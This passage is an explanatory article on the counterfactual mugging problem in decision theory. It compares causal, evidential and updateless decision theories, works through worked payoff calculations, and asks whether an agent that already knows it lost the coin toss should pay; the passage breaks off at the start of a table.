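# Counterfactual mugging when the agent already knows it has lost the coin toss

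## The problem and the two ways of calculating the answer

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Omega, an imaginary being who predicts people's decisions reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. In the version people argue about, Omega appears, explains these rules, reports that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

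The $10,000 is counterfactual because it belongs to an outcome that did not happen. An agent who pays loses $100 and receives nothing, which is why the transaction resembles a mugging. But an agent who heard of the deal before the toss would have good reason to promise to pay, because an even chance of winning $10,000 far outweighs an even chance of losing $100.

Vladimir Nesov gave the problem its name and usual form in March 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning". "Winning" alludes to the forum's slogan that rational agents should win, meaning that they should end up with better results. The slogan can be used to support either choice, because an agent who refuses after losing the toss ends up with more money than one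 who pays, but agents who refuse never receive $10,000 from Omega.

The idea is a little older than the name "counterfactual mugging". Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists a blog post of 30 May 2007 in which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a decision procedure that Joshua Von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, had worked out. In one of Von Korff's examples, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller may give the beggar a penny, and the god gives a gold coin to exactly those travellers who would have given the penny had they met a beggar instead. Von Korff's procedure was to choose the plan for all future decisions that has the best expected outcome now, and then stick to it, so his traveller gives the penny. Easwaran found this very odd for a self-interested traveller who has already met the beggar, though he granted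 that it looks like the best plan beforehand.

Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) has a related case in which the agent has to deduce how the random event turned out. Drescher later wrote on LessWrong that he preferred Nesov's case, because in it Omega tells the agent the result and has to simulate the agent only once, whereas his own case needed two simulations.

### The conditions Nesov attached

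Several of Nesov's stipulations drop out of short retellings, and each of them closes off an easy reason to pay.

The agent knows that Omega is honest, that it really tossed the coin, and that it really would have paid. Paying or refusing has no side effects, so the agent has no reputation to protect and no gratitude to earn.

The encounter also happens only once. If Omega came back every week with a fresh coin, paying today could earn $10,000 next week, so ordinary self-interest would favour paying. According to LessWrong's reference entry on the problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, gave this reason for paying in a repeated version, and CDT, defined below, seems to recommend paying in that version too. Yudkowsky also argued that most people say yes when they imagine Omega as a regular feature of their world who often asks such questions. Intuitions in favour of paying should therefore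 be treated with caution, because some of them may come from picturing the repeated game.

Nesov also ruled out commitment in advance. Someone who knew of the deal before the toss could sign a contract with a third party that made them forfeit $1,000 for refusing Omega, so that paying $100 would be cheaper than refusing. Nesov's agent cannot do this because it learns of the game and the result of the toss at the same time, after the coin has landed.

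On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the world. If Omega's coin were a quantum device, half the branches would contain a version of the agent who collects $10,000, and paying the $100 would really benefit that version. In a postscript to the post, Nesov therefore asks the reader to assume a deterministic coin, one that lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches, and to ignore the rest. Nobody then receives the $10,000 in a way that the agent cares about. Drescher likewise said that forfeiting the money is easier to justify with a quantum coin, because the original probabilities then describe a physical distribution.

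### Prediction, and two standard theories of choice

The standard example of a predictor in decision theory is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. Nesov's post refers to an earlier post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, in which Omega sets down two boxes and leaves. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the person would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The person may take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

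The two theories that dominate the debate about this case differ over how an agent should estimate what would happen if it performed a given act. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act that it can expect to cause the best outcome. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes both calculations. An EDT agent treats the supposition that it performs the act as evidence and calculates its expected utility given that evidence. (Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome; here it can be a dollar amount.) A CDT agent can use a diagram of causes and effects. It cuts the links that lead into its own act, sets the act to the option it is considering, and traces only the effects of that act.

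In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent takes both boxes because Omega has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. The EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is in it. If Omega is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the person makes, one-boxers receive $990,000 on average and two-boxers $11,000.

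Counterfactual mugging differs from this because the agent receives a decisive piece of information before it acts. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible situations before it receives a certain piece of information. Updating means revising those probabilities in light of the new information, so that the possibilities the information rules out drop to zero and the probabilities of the others rise to sum to 1. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In Nesov's problem, the only observation that requires an action is "the coin landed tails and Omega wants $100". The agent therefore has just two policies to compare, paying when asked and refusing when asked.

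### The two calculations

Ex ante, meaning before the result of the toss is known, each side of the coin has probability one half. We assume for now that Omega never makes mistakes.

| Policy | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The figure of $4,950 is Nesov's: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100.

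Once the agent updates on "tails", it assigns probability zero to heads and one to tails. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

Both calculations are correct, and they use the same payoffs, the same description of Omega and the same goals for the agent. They differ only in the weight they give to heads, which is one half in one and zero in the other, so arithmetic cannot settle which should guide the decision.

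CDT and EDT, as ordinarily applied, use the updated weights, so an agent following either theory refuses to pay. The CDT agent reasons that handing over $100 causes only the loss of $100, because the toss and the prediction are in the past.

Refusal is more surprising in an EDT agent, which trusts Omega's predictions enough to give up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. In Nesov's problem, paying is evidence that Omega would have predicted payment, and hence that the agent would have received $10,000 had the coin landed heads. But the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so this evidence does not raise the amount it expects to have. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent does not yet know what is in the opaque box when it chooses, so its choice can be evidence about the contents.

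CDT and EDT can also disagree when the agent is asked before it hears the result of the toss. In an example from LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory, Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and simulating it. Before the scan, both a CDT agent and an EDT agent would commit to paying, since the scan will pick up the commitment. Between the scan and the announcement of the result, the EDT agent would still commit, because it regards its own choice as closely correlated with the simulation's. The CDT agent would decline, because a promise costs it $50 on average and can no longer influence the scan. Once the agent hears "tails", the EDT agent refuses too.

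The entry calls this pattern dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent with a chance to commit early would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it makes in the moment. The entry assumes that the agent gives no probability to being the simulation inside Omega's prediction. An agent that takes this possibility seriously may have a reason to pay even under CDT or EDT.

### Updateless decision theory

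In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), Wei Dai proposed a theory on which the agent keeps the original weights. The name updateless decision theory (UDT) came later. On UDT, an agent should choose the policy that is best by its prior, without updating on what it has observed, and then do what that policy prescribes.

Dai treats the agent as a program S whose input is everything it remembers and perceives. For each possible output, S works out what would follow, everywhere in the world, if it gave that output on that input. The consequences include what the agent's body does and the result of any other computation that depends on S, such as Omega's prediction. If Omega works out what S would do when asked for $100, S's output on that input also determines the prediction. Nothing physical has to travel from the agent to Omega for this to happen, just as two calculators given the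 same sum display the same result without being connected.

Dai then writes Nesov's problem as a short program. (He has Omega ask for money on heads; the labels here follow Nesov.) The agent starts with a balance of $100. On tails, the balance falls by $100 if S gives the money. On heads, it rises by $10,000 if Omega predicts that S would give the money. The agent maximises the average of the two final balances. An agent that pays ends with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050. One that refuses ends with $100 either way, so the gap is again $4,950. The agent never sets the probability of heads to zero, although its input includes the news that the coin landed tails.

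The contrast with the ordinary rules can be written in symbols. Let *x* be what the agent has observed, *d* a possible act, *f* a possible policy, and *o* a possible outcome with utility U(*o*). Σ is the sum over all outcomes.

- EDT: perform the act *d* with the highest Σ P(*o* | *d*, *x*) U(*o*).
- CDT: perform the act *d* with the highest Σ P(*o* | do(*d*), *x*) U(*o*), where "do" marks the cutting of links described above.
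- UDT: find the policy *f* with the highest Σ P(*o* | *f*) U(*o*), then perform *f*(*x*), the act that this policy assigns to *x*.

In the rules for EDT and CDT, the observation *x* appears in the probability, so it changes the weights given to the outcomes. In the rule for UDT, *x* appears only at the end, when the agent looks up what its chosen policy prescribes. McAllister (2011) notes in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that the agent's main calculation therefore does not depend on any input, and that an agent that remembers its best policy need never calculate an expected utility again.

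In Nesov's problem, an agent following the UDT rule compares the expected value of paying when asked, $4,950, with the $0 expected from refusing. It selects "pay when asked", then observes tails and pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a plain-language post from 2010, explains that the agent's decision affects both the heads-universe and the tails-universe, which have equal weight, and that finding out which one it is in doesn't change those weights.

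The rule above is Dai's revised version, from February 2010. In his original version the agent chose a single output for the input it had received. The LessWrong entry on UDT shows why he changed it with an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20, but pays nothing if the agent's choice differs from what it would have chosen on seeing the other side. Under the original rule the agent can settle for $10 if its prior leads it to expect that it would also have chosen $10 on seeing the other side. Under the revised rule it picks a whole policy, so it takes $20 whichever side it sees. Nesov's problem asks for an act on only one side of the coin, so the two versions give the same answer there.

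The idea of choosing by policy predates Dai. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to David Gauthier, who in 1994 advocated making decisions by selecting global policies, and they mention a procedure similar to Dai's from Christopher Meacham in 2010. Choosing a policy is separate from not updating. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which translates several decision theories into one kind of causal diagram, makes the separation explicit. In its account, an agent that is to act as it would ideally have precommitted to act has to choose its decision rule instead of its single decision, and it also has to stop conditioning on its observations. An agent that compared policies but weighed them by what it knows after the toss would value the policy of paying at −$100.

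UDT's recommendation therefore depends on the prior. Let *h* be the prior probability of heads, with Omega still infallible. Paying when asked has an expected value of 10,000*h* − 100(1 − *h*) dollars, which is positive whenever *h* is above 1/101, or just under one per cent, so paying can be the better policy even if the coin is heavily biased towards tails. But an agent that first adopts UDT after hearing "tails" may have a prior that already includes that result, in which case it should refuse under the same rule.

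### The same structure without Omega

Omega's unusual behavior can make the problem look contrived. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, complained that Nesov's version feels like an attempt to trick the reader, and he devised a card game that avoids this. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's losses are arranged so that he does best by stating his probability honestly. He cannot see Alice's face, but he reasons very well about what sort of player she is.

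Suppose Alice has drawn Low. If she shows it, Bob states a probability of zero and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and Bob knows that she hides every card, he states one half and she loses 25 cents. Showing therefore saves her 25 cents on this card. But if her policy is to show Low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is High and state a probability of one, and she will lose a dollar. Averaged over the two cards, showing Low loses her 50 cents a game, compared with 25 cents for never showing.

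Alice with a Low card is in the same position as Nesov's agent on tails. She can save 25 cents by revealing her card, and staying silent would benefit her only in the case where she drew the High card. The game adds a familiar motive for silence, since keeping a secret requires staying silent even when there is nothing to hide. Whether it also shows that she should stay silent in a single game, when she already holds the Low card, is the same question as whether Nesov's agent should pay on tails.

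### How good the predictor must be

Infallible predictors do not exist, but the ex ante case for paying holds even with a surprisingly poor predictor. Soares and Fallenstein call it a common misconception that problems of this kind arise only with perfect prediction, and Dai's treatment requires only that choosing to pay make a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely.

The margin is easy to work out. Let *a* be the probability that Omega predicts correctly, the same for people who would pay and people who would refuse. A payer loses $100 on tails and on heads collects the prize with probability *a*:

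0.5 × *a* × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000*a* − $50.

A refuser loses nothing on tails, and on heads collects the prize when Omega mistakes them for a payer:

0.5 × (1 − *a*) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000*a*.

Paying is better when $5,000*a* − $50 exceeds $5,000 − $5,000*a*, which reduces to 10,000*a* > 5,050, or *a* > 0.505.

| Accuracy *a* | Pay when asked | Refuse when asked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $2,450 | $2,500 |
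| 0.505 | $2,475 | $2,475 |
| 0.60 | $2,950 | $2,000 |
| 0.90 | $4,450 | $500 |
| 1.00 | $4,950 | $0 |

Because the prize is a hundred times the price, paying has the higher expected value before the toss even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. For a prize *B* and a price *C*, Omega's accuracy must exceed ½ + *C*/(2*B*), so a prize only twice the price would require an accuracy above 75 per cent. If Omega is better at recognising one type of person than the other, then at Nesov's stakes a payer's chance of being taken for a payer must exceed a refuser's by more than one percentage point.

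These figures treat every dollar as equally valuable, as Dai's calculation does. If losing $100 would be a serious hardship for the agent, it would take a better predictor or a bigger prize to justify a policy of paying. Neither Omega's accuracy nor the size of the prize affects the other calculation, because once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying costs $100 and wins nothing.

### The question

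On nearly every view, an agent that can bind itself before the toss to pay should do so. According to the LessWrong entry on counterfactual mugging, the whole disagreement is about an agent that did not bind itself. This agent had never heard of Omega's game until now, and has signed no contract, made no promise and formed no plan about such offers. It knows that the coin landed tails and believes everything Omega has told it. Can it be rational for this agent to hand over the $100?

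## What happens when updateless reasoning is adopted after the toss is known

Suppose the agent first learns about updateless decision theory (UDT) when Omega is already waiting for the $100. The agent sees that people who choose policies by their original probabilities do well with reliable predictors, and it wants to be one of them. UDT agents usually pay in counterfactual mugging, so it may seem that an agent who adopts UDT now should pay too.

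But the agent does not follow UDT yet, so it needs a reason to start that would persuade an agent that still updates. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a 2023 LessWrong post, examines what could lead someone who was not an ideal UDT agent from the outset to act like one. It points out that whenever updateless and ordinary reasoning recommend different choices, the updateless choice looks bad from the agent's current perspective, more or less by definition. The agent's reason for adopting UDT therefore cannot be that UDT recommends it.

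### The argument for refusing

The argument that a late adopter should refuse has five steps.

1. Adopting a decision procedure is an act. The agent performs it at a particular moment and could do something else instead.
2. The agent should judge this act as it judges any other, by the probabilities it has when it acts.
3. The agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so it gives heads a probability of zero.
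4. The agent can choose between two procedures that differ only in how they treat the present request. Under both, it fixes its policies by today's probabilities and keeps to them whatever it learns later. Under one it also pays Omega now, and under the other it refuses. Let *V* be the value it expects from everything it has yet to encounter. *V* is the same either way, because Omega will not return and the payment has no side effects. The procedure that includes paying is worth *V* − $100, and the other is worth *V*.
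5. The agent should therefore adopt the procedure that is updateless about everything it does not yet know and refuses this one request.

Suppose a different predictor, with a fresh coin, will make the agent the same offer tomorrow. *V* then includes $4,950, which the agent can expect under either procedure. Refusing to pay today does not affect tomorrow's offer, because tomorrow's predictor bases its decision on what the agent will do about tomorrow's coin. An agent that accepts the argument will still pay later muggers and take one box in later Newcomb problems. It departs from full updatelessness only for results it already knew when it adopted the procedure.

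Refusing to pay does not break the UDT rule if the agent's prior dates from after Omega's announcement, because that prior gives heads no weight. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* described a dilemma for payers. Either the agent uses an old prior and has to explain why it should ignore what it now believes, or its prior already includes Omega and the result, in which case paying only loses it money. Some defenders of paying choose the old prior and propose a particular earlier state of knowledge from which the agent should reason.

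Most of the dispute is about step 2, the claim that the agent should judge the adoption by its present probabilities. Before the toss, an agent choosing between the two procedures in step 4 would have ranked them the other way round, because "pay everyone except this one predictor" gives up an expected $4,950 by the original probabilities. The earlier and later agents agree about the payoffs, and both calculate correctly. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, defends judging from the later agent's standpoint. In a Newcomb-type case, DiGiovanni separates an earlier self, who would gain if the predictor expected one-boxing, from a later self, who has to do the one-boxing and gains nothing by it, and sees no independent reason to judge whether the later self "wins" from any standpoint but its own.

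A different objection is to step 1. People usually adopt a theory of rationality because they come to think it true, not because adopting it benefits them. An agent convinced that UDT is correct therefore has no need to ask whether adopting it is profitable. The 2023 post also considers this route, which it describes as rejecting all the rival theories and jumping straight to UDT, but expresses doubt that this settles much. UDT does not specify how to select a prior, and an agent that gives weight to something it knows to be false owes some justification for doing so. If an agent adopts UDT after learning that the coin landed tails, UDT will tell it to pay only if it uses a probability of heads that it no longer holds, so it needs a further argument about priors.

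### Why adopting late can work in Newcomb's problem

Late adoption is better regarded than this argument suggests because it does well in Newcomb's problem. In the version with two transparent boxes, the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes an agent that faces this choice without having made any commitment, realises that it would have liked to commit to taking one box, and so takes one box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, such an agent almost always gets the $1,000,000, just as it would if it had committed beforehand.

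An agent who sees tails can reason in the same way, and it ends up $100 poorer. In the transparent-box problem, an agent's way of deciding largely determines whether it ever sees a full box, so agents who would take both boxes rarely see one. But how people decide has no effect on Omega's coin. Payers and refusers see tails equally often, and among the agents who see tails, the refusers are always richer.

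That contrast explains why paying feels less natural than one-boxing, but the argument above still applies to one-boxing. Once the agent can see the million, leaving the other box behind costs it $1,000 by its present probabilities. The same five steps imply that an agent that first considers how to decide while looking at a full box should adopt a procedure that takes both boxes this time. Anyone who is confident that the agent should take only one box therefore has a reason to doubt step 2, and would need another reason for refusing to pay Omega.

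### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Paying looks good as a policy, so an agent might hope that comparing policies would be enough to make it pay, even if it kept its updated probabilities. The table compares this change with the larger one of going back to the original probabilities. Each cell gives the agent's expected gain from paying rather than refusing, assuming Omega is infallible.

| | Updated probabilities (heads 0, tails 1) | Original probabilities (heads ½, tails ½) |
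|---|---|---|
| **Choose an act** | −$100: refuse | −$50 if the act cannot affect the prediction: refuse. +$4,950 if the act settles what Omega predicted: pay |
| **Choose a policy** | −$100: refuse | +$4,950: pay |

Comparing policies achieves nothing in the left-hand column, because the whole merit of the policy "pay when asked" lies in what happens on heads.

The cell for choosing an act by the original probabilities holds two answers because the result depends on whether the agent's choice is taken to determine Omega's prediction. A strict causal reasoner treats the prediction as already fixed, so handing over money on tails costs it $100 half the time and brings in nothing, and it refuses. Under the original version of Dai's theory, the agent's choice on tails also determines the prediction, so it pays. The link to the prediction is easier to see when the agent chooses a policy, because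 Omega predicts the agent's rule for responding to a request.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* warns that selecting a policy while conditioning on observations "will not have the desired effect", and notes that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which doing so gives a different answer from choosing act by act. For this reason, the paper prefers the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection". It suggests treating every decision theory as a way of evaluating decision rules, with some theories conditioning the evaluation on the current observation and others not.

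Their comparison of six theories on the transparent-box problem fits this. They pair each of three ways of relating a choice to its outcome (evidence, physical causation and "logical" causation, where the agent's choice also fixes what every copy of its procedure does) with updating and with not updating. The three theories that update take both boxes, and the other three take only one. The main question for an agent that has seen tails is therefore what could justify not updating. Adopting a new procedure does not justify this if the agent uses a theory that updates to evaluate the adoption.

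### Son of X

Decision theorists use "Son of X" to mean the procedure that an agent following theory X would replace its own with, given the chance. The usual example is a CDT agent that knows it will face Newcomb's problem next week. If it doesn't change itself, it will take both boxes. But it can see that rewriting itself now into an agent that takes one box will cause Omega to predict one-boxing, so by its own causal standards it should do so, and the resulting procedure is Son of CDT.

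Such an agent does not need to foresee each problem. According to *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, it can make a single "meta-commitment" to act from now on as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, had it known about the problem when it made the meta-commitment. An agent that did this last year pays Omega today, even if it learns of the game and the result at the same time. Last year it would have given this toss even odds, so it would have wanted to commit to paying.

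The date of the meta-commitment also limits what it can justify. The post's author applies this limit to anyone born into the problem, meaning anyone who already knew they had lost the toss when they first considered how to decide. If Omega asks for payment before the agent has changed itself, becoming Son of X does not justify paying. The author considers versions of UDT that rest on this kind of self-modification relatively unproblematic, but thinks they cannot justify ignoring any fact the agent started out knowing.

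Scott Garrabrant finds the notion of Son of X unsatisfying. It is opaque, because one has to work out what X would turn into before one can say anything about what the result will do. It also lacks a motivation of its own, since someone with a good reason to like the successor would presumably have given it a better name. Yet he also argues that an updateless agent and a successor are the same thing in one setting, where an agent can rewrite itself and its computing power grows over time. Early on, with little power, the agent chooses the program it will run later. That program is updateless about the harder facts, because its instructions were written before the agent had worked them out, and it is by definition the early agent's successor.

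In Garrabrant's setting, an agent can learn something by calculation as well as by being told. Some versions of counterfactual mugging replace the coin with a digit of π, and Omega asks for money if, for example, the digit is odd. An agent that adopts an updateless procedure before computing the trillionth digit can pay if that digit turns out to be odd, because it was uncertain when it adopted the procedure. An agent that already knows the digit is odd is in the same position as Nesov's agent on tails, or perhaps a worse one, since no possible world contains the other result.

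In a comment on Garrabrant's argument, Nesov accepts that a planning agent can change itself to preserve its values when observations arrive, but he does not think this produces the right values, because the successor ignores counterfactuals outside the future of the moment at which the agent changed itself. An agent that rewrites itself at noon will always give weight to possibilities that were open at noon, even after learning that they did not come about, but will never give weight to possibilities that had closed by 11.59. If the agent learned at 11.59 that its coin had landed tails, its successor will therefore care about both outcomes of any coin that was still open at noon, but will give no weight to the possibility that its own coin landed heads.

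Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, thinks it is right to pay because the purpose of decision theory is to work out in advance how to act. But he grants that even an agent following UDT should refuse if its prior already contains the news that it is in the world where Omega asks for the money. He thinks only builders who already knew the result, and felt no urge to be updateless about it themselves, would make such an agent. When a CDT agent rewrites itself to become updateless, the moment of rewriting determines which muggings its successor will pay. He finds it sensible, for instance, to refuse a mugging based on the first digit of π.

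Demski does not think the concession weakens his position much. An agent that learns to be updateless will refuse a finite number of muggings and pay in all the rest, so from outside it seems to make a few mistakes before getting it right. On his view, what an agent does in any single mugging is more or less up to the agent, but it clearly should not refuse forever. This is a reasonable standard for an agent that will face many muggings. Nesov's agent will face only one, so it can refuse and still meet Demski's standard.

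### When the agent adopts the procedure

An agent's successor depends on when the change happens relative to the toss, Omega's prediction, and the agent's learning of the result. The next table shows what the successor does when Omega later asks it for $100.

| When the agent adopts | Son of CDT | Son of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss and the prediction | Pays | Pays |
| After the toss but before the prediction, not knowing the result | Pays | Pays |
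| After the prediction, not knowing the result | Refuses | May pay |
| After learning that the coin landed tails | Refuses | Refuses |

The toss itself makes no difference to an agent that cannot see the result, because heads and tails are still equally likely from its perspective. If Omega has not yet made its prediction, adopting a policy of paying can still cause a favourable one, and the policy is worth $4,950 under either theory.

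CDT and EDT disagree about committing to pay once Omega has made its prediction. As in the earlier scan example, the commitment then costs the CDT agent $50 on average and cannot improve the prediction, while the EDT agent treats it as evidence of a favourable one. The 2023 post describes a case where Omega approaches an agent that has already become updateless, but says it made its prediction before the agent did so. Son of CDT refuses to pay, while Son of EDT can still reason its way to paying.

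Son of EDT may pay, depending on how Omega predicts. If Omega foresaw that the agent would come across UDT and adopt it, then adopting it is good evidence of a favourable prediction. But if Omega examined only the agent's old procedure and assumed that it would stay in place, adopting UDT is no evidence about the prediction, and an EDT agent that understood this would refuse, just as a CDT agent does. At Nesov's stakes the evidence need not be strong, since the margin of one percentage point from the earlier calculation applies here too.

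Son of CDT therefore takes account of predictions that depend causally on its own creation and disregards the rest. A successor that also took account of older predictions would do better against predictors who had foreseen it, but the CDT agent does not count this as a benefit of its choice, because it cannot cause a prediction that already exists. By its reckoning, disregarding old predictions gains an average of $50 for every mugging with an old prediction and an unknown coin, and $1,000 for every Newcomb problem with an old prediction, so it builds its successor to disregard them.

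A CDT agent's choice depends on when Omega collected its information, not on when Omega made its prediction. Suppose Omega scans the agent on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Wednesday, and Omega works out its prediction on Friday from Monday's scan alone. The prediction comes after the change but isn't caused by it, so Son of CDT refuses to pay in this case too.

Adopting a policy of paying before hearing how the coin landed, rather than after, can be worth thousands of dollars to an agent. If Omega explained the rules and said it had tossed the coin, but paused before giving the result, an EDT agent should adopt the policy during the pause. A CDT agent should do the same if Omega had not yet collected the information for its prediction. Neither would gain anything by adopting the policy after hearing the result. Nesov's agent learns of the game and the result at the same time, so it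 falls in the last row of the table unless it had already adopted some general procedure.

### Partial evidence about the toss

The argument for refusing has definite implications for an agent that is neither ignorant of the result nor certain of it. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), a post addressed to people who would pay, asks where the two 0.5s in the standard calculation come from. On the late-adoption argument, they come from the agent's beliefs when it adopts its procedure, so an agent with different beliefs at that time would use different numbers.

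Suppose the agent adopts updateless reasoning before Omega makes its request, and Omega's prediction depends on what the agent adopts. If Omega is infallible and the agent gives tails probability *p* when it adopts, the earlier formula for a biased coin makes a policy of paying worth 10,000 − 10,100*p* dollars. Paying is better when *p* is below 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990, so the agent benefits only if it is still less than about 99% sure of tails at that point.

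The evidence can come from any source, such as witnesses who each report the toss correctly nine times out of ten, independently of one another. If one witness reports tails, *p* is 0.9 and the agent should still adopt a policy of paying, which is worth $910 to it. A second report of tails raises *p* to 81/82, or about 0.988, and the agent should still commit to paying because the policy is worth about $23. After a third, *p* is 729/730 and the policy has an expected loss of about $86, so the agent should commit to refusing.

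| Probability of tails at adoption | Gain from a policy of paying, Omega infallible | Gain from a policy of paying, Omega 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $4,950 | $3,950 |
| 0.90 | $910 | $710 |
| 0.98 | $102 | $62 |
| 0.99 | $1 | −$19 |
| 0.995 | −$49.50 | −$59.50 |
| 1.00 | −$100 | −$100 |

A less accurate Omega lowers the threshold a little. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *a*, whether the agent would pay or refuse, the agent should commit to paying as long as the odds of tails against heads are below 100(2*a* − 1) to 1. The limit is 100 to 1 for an infallible Omega, 80 to 1 at 90 per cent accuracy, and 20 to 1 at 60 per cent, which is a probability of tails of about 0.952.

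For a CDT agent, the formula applies only if the prediction depends on the adoption. If Omega has already predicted, the policy of paying costs this agent $100*p* on average and gains it nothing, so it should refuse whenever *p* is above zero. For an EDT agent, the formula applies both before and after the prediction, provided the adoption remains good evidence of what Omega predicted.

So the recommendation to refuse applies only when the agent is nearly certain it has lost the toss. The threshold is this high because the prize is a hundred times the price; if the prize were only twice the price, the threshold would be two thirds. At Nesov's stakes, an agent can have strong evidence that it has lost and still do best, by its own current estimate, to bind itself to pay.

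It follows, uncomfortably, that two agents with the same evidence and goals should respond differently to the same request. Suppose both know today that the coin landed tails. One adopted an updateless procedure yesterday, when it thought tails 98 per cent likely, and the other adopted the same kind of procedure this morning, a minute after Omega told it the result. The first should pay and the second should refuse. A defender of paying can fairly object that the difference in timing seems too slight to justify different choices. A defender of refusing can reply that adopting the procedure yesterday had an expected value of $102 for the first agent, while the second had no such bargain available. Someone who bought a lottery ticket before the draw was not foolish to do so, but that gives nobody a reason to buy the losing ticket afterwards.

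The second agent also cannot get back below the threshold by doubting that the coin landed tails. If the coin really landed heads, Omega is either asking for money on heads or lying about the result. Either way, Omega is not running the game it described, and the agent has no reason to expect that the $10,000 is available in the way the formula assumes. Nesov's stipulation that Omega is honest rules out such doubts anyway.

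### Agents that cannot make exceptions

The argument for refusing assumes that the agent can become updateless from now on, except about this request. An agent that can edit its own decision procedure line by line can make that exception, but a human may not be able to, because people change themselves mostly by forming habits and committing to principles, which do not come with exceptions for a single occasion.

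Suppose the agent can only adopt "always pay" or "never pay", and that it gives probability *r* to one later encounter in which it could expect to gain $4,950 by being a payer. Adopting "always pay" is then worth $4,950*r* − $100, which is positive when *r* is above 100/4,950, or about 0.02. An agent that currently gives such an encounter at least a one-in-forty chance should therefore adopt "always pay", which means paying the $100 now.

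The discussion of *Precommitting to paying Omega*, a LessWrong post from March 2009, contains a version of this idea. The post's author concedes that an agent who sees tails ends up with more money by changing strategy to "keep $100 in this instance only". But someone who expects many more muggings should distrust this exception, because the same reasoning will produce another one next time, when it will lose them money. Another contributor describes how institutions try to prevent such second thoughts. In the Cold War, a government that wanted its threat of nuclear retaliation to be credible could appoint officers who really would fire, test them with simulated attacks and remove those who held back. Such a system would also exclude an officer who would carry out every order except a retaliation order that had become pointless.

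The strength of this argument depends on whether the agent can really change itself. If it does, it will not face the same temptation with tomorrow's coin, because it makes an exception only for results it knew when it changed. An agent that merely resolves to do better could still reason the same way tomorrow.

Even an agent restricted to coarse rules has the easier option of refusing today and adopting "always pay" after Omega has gone. The coarse rule therefore requires payment now only if refusing would make the agent less reliable later. Let *d* be the amount by which one refusal lowers the probability that the agent will go on to be a dependable payer. Paying now is worth it only if *r* × *d* is above about 0.02. If one refusal makes later backsliding ten percentage points more likely, the probability of a later encounter must be above about 0.2, rather than 0.02. Paying at that probability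 can still be ordinary prudence, which may explain why some people would be wise to pay.

But it does so by changing the problem, because Nesov's Omega never returns. *Precommitting to paying Omega* sets a stricter condition, in which Omega convinces the agent that this is the last Newcomb-like problem it will ever face, so no other predictor can reward a habit of paying either. Nesov's ban on side effects also rules out any effect on the agent's character. Under these conditions *r* is zero, so the rule "always pay" is worth −$100 and "never pay" is worth nothing. An agent that can adopt only coarse rules should therefore refuse, as should an agent that can write exceptions.

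## Which earlier state of knowledge the agent should reason from

The argument for refusing uses the agent's current probabilities to judge whether it should adopt a procedure. A defender of paying can instead have the agent apply the UDT rule directly to the request, without asking whether to adopt it. The agent compares the policies of paying and refusing from a state of knowledge that doesn't include the coin's result, then does what the better policy prescribes. From that state, paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing $0, so the agent pays.

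To set aside the result of the toss, the agent must also set aside Omega's request for money, because Omega asks only on tails and the agent could deduce the result from the request. It must still remember the rules, that the coin is fair and that Omega is reliable. It then reasons like someone who has heard the terms and is waiting for the toss.

Nesov's agent learns the terms of the game and the result of the toss together, so it never knows the terms without the result. Nesov accepts this and calls it the whole point of the problem. On his account, theorists construct a hypothetical state of knowledge that includes the terms but not the result.

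Demski makes a similar observation in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). In Newcomb's problem, a theorist can copy the agent's prior from the description. But the description of counterfactual mugging already includes the result of the toss, so the theorist has to work back to a prior that gives heads and tails equal odds. Demski thinks this step deserves much more study than it gets. Whether the agent should defer to an earlier state of knowledge at all is a separate question, but if it should, it still has to know which one to use.

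### Three candidates

| Standpoint | What the agent knows there | Recommendation | What it requires |
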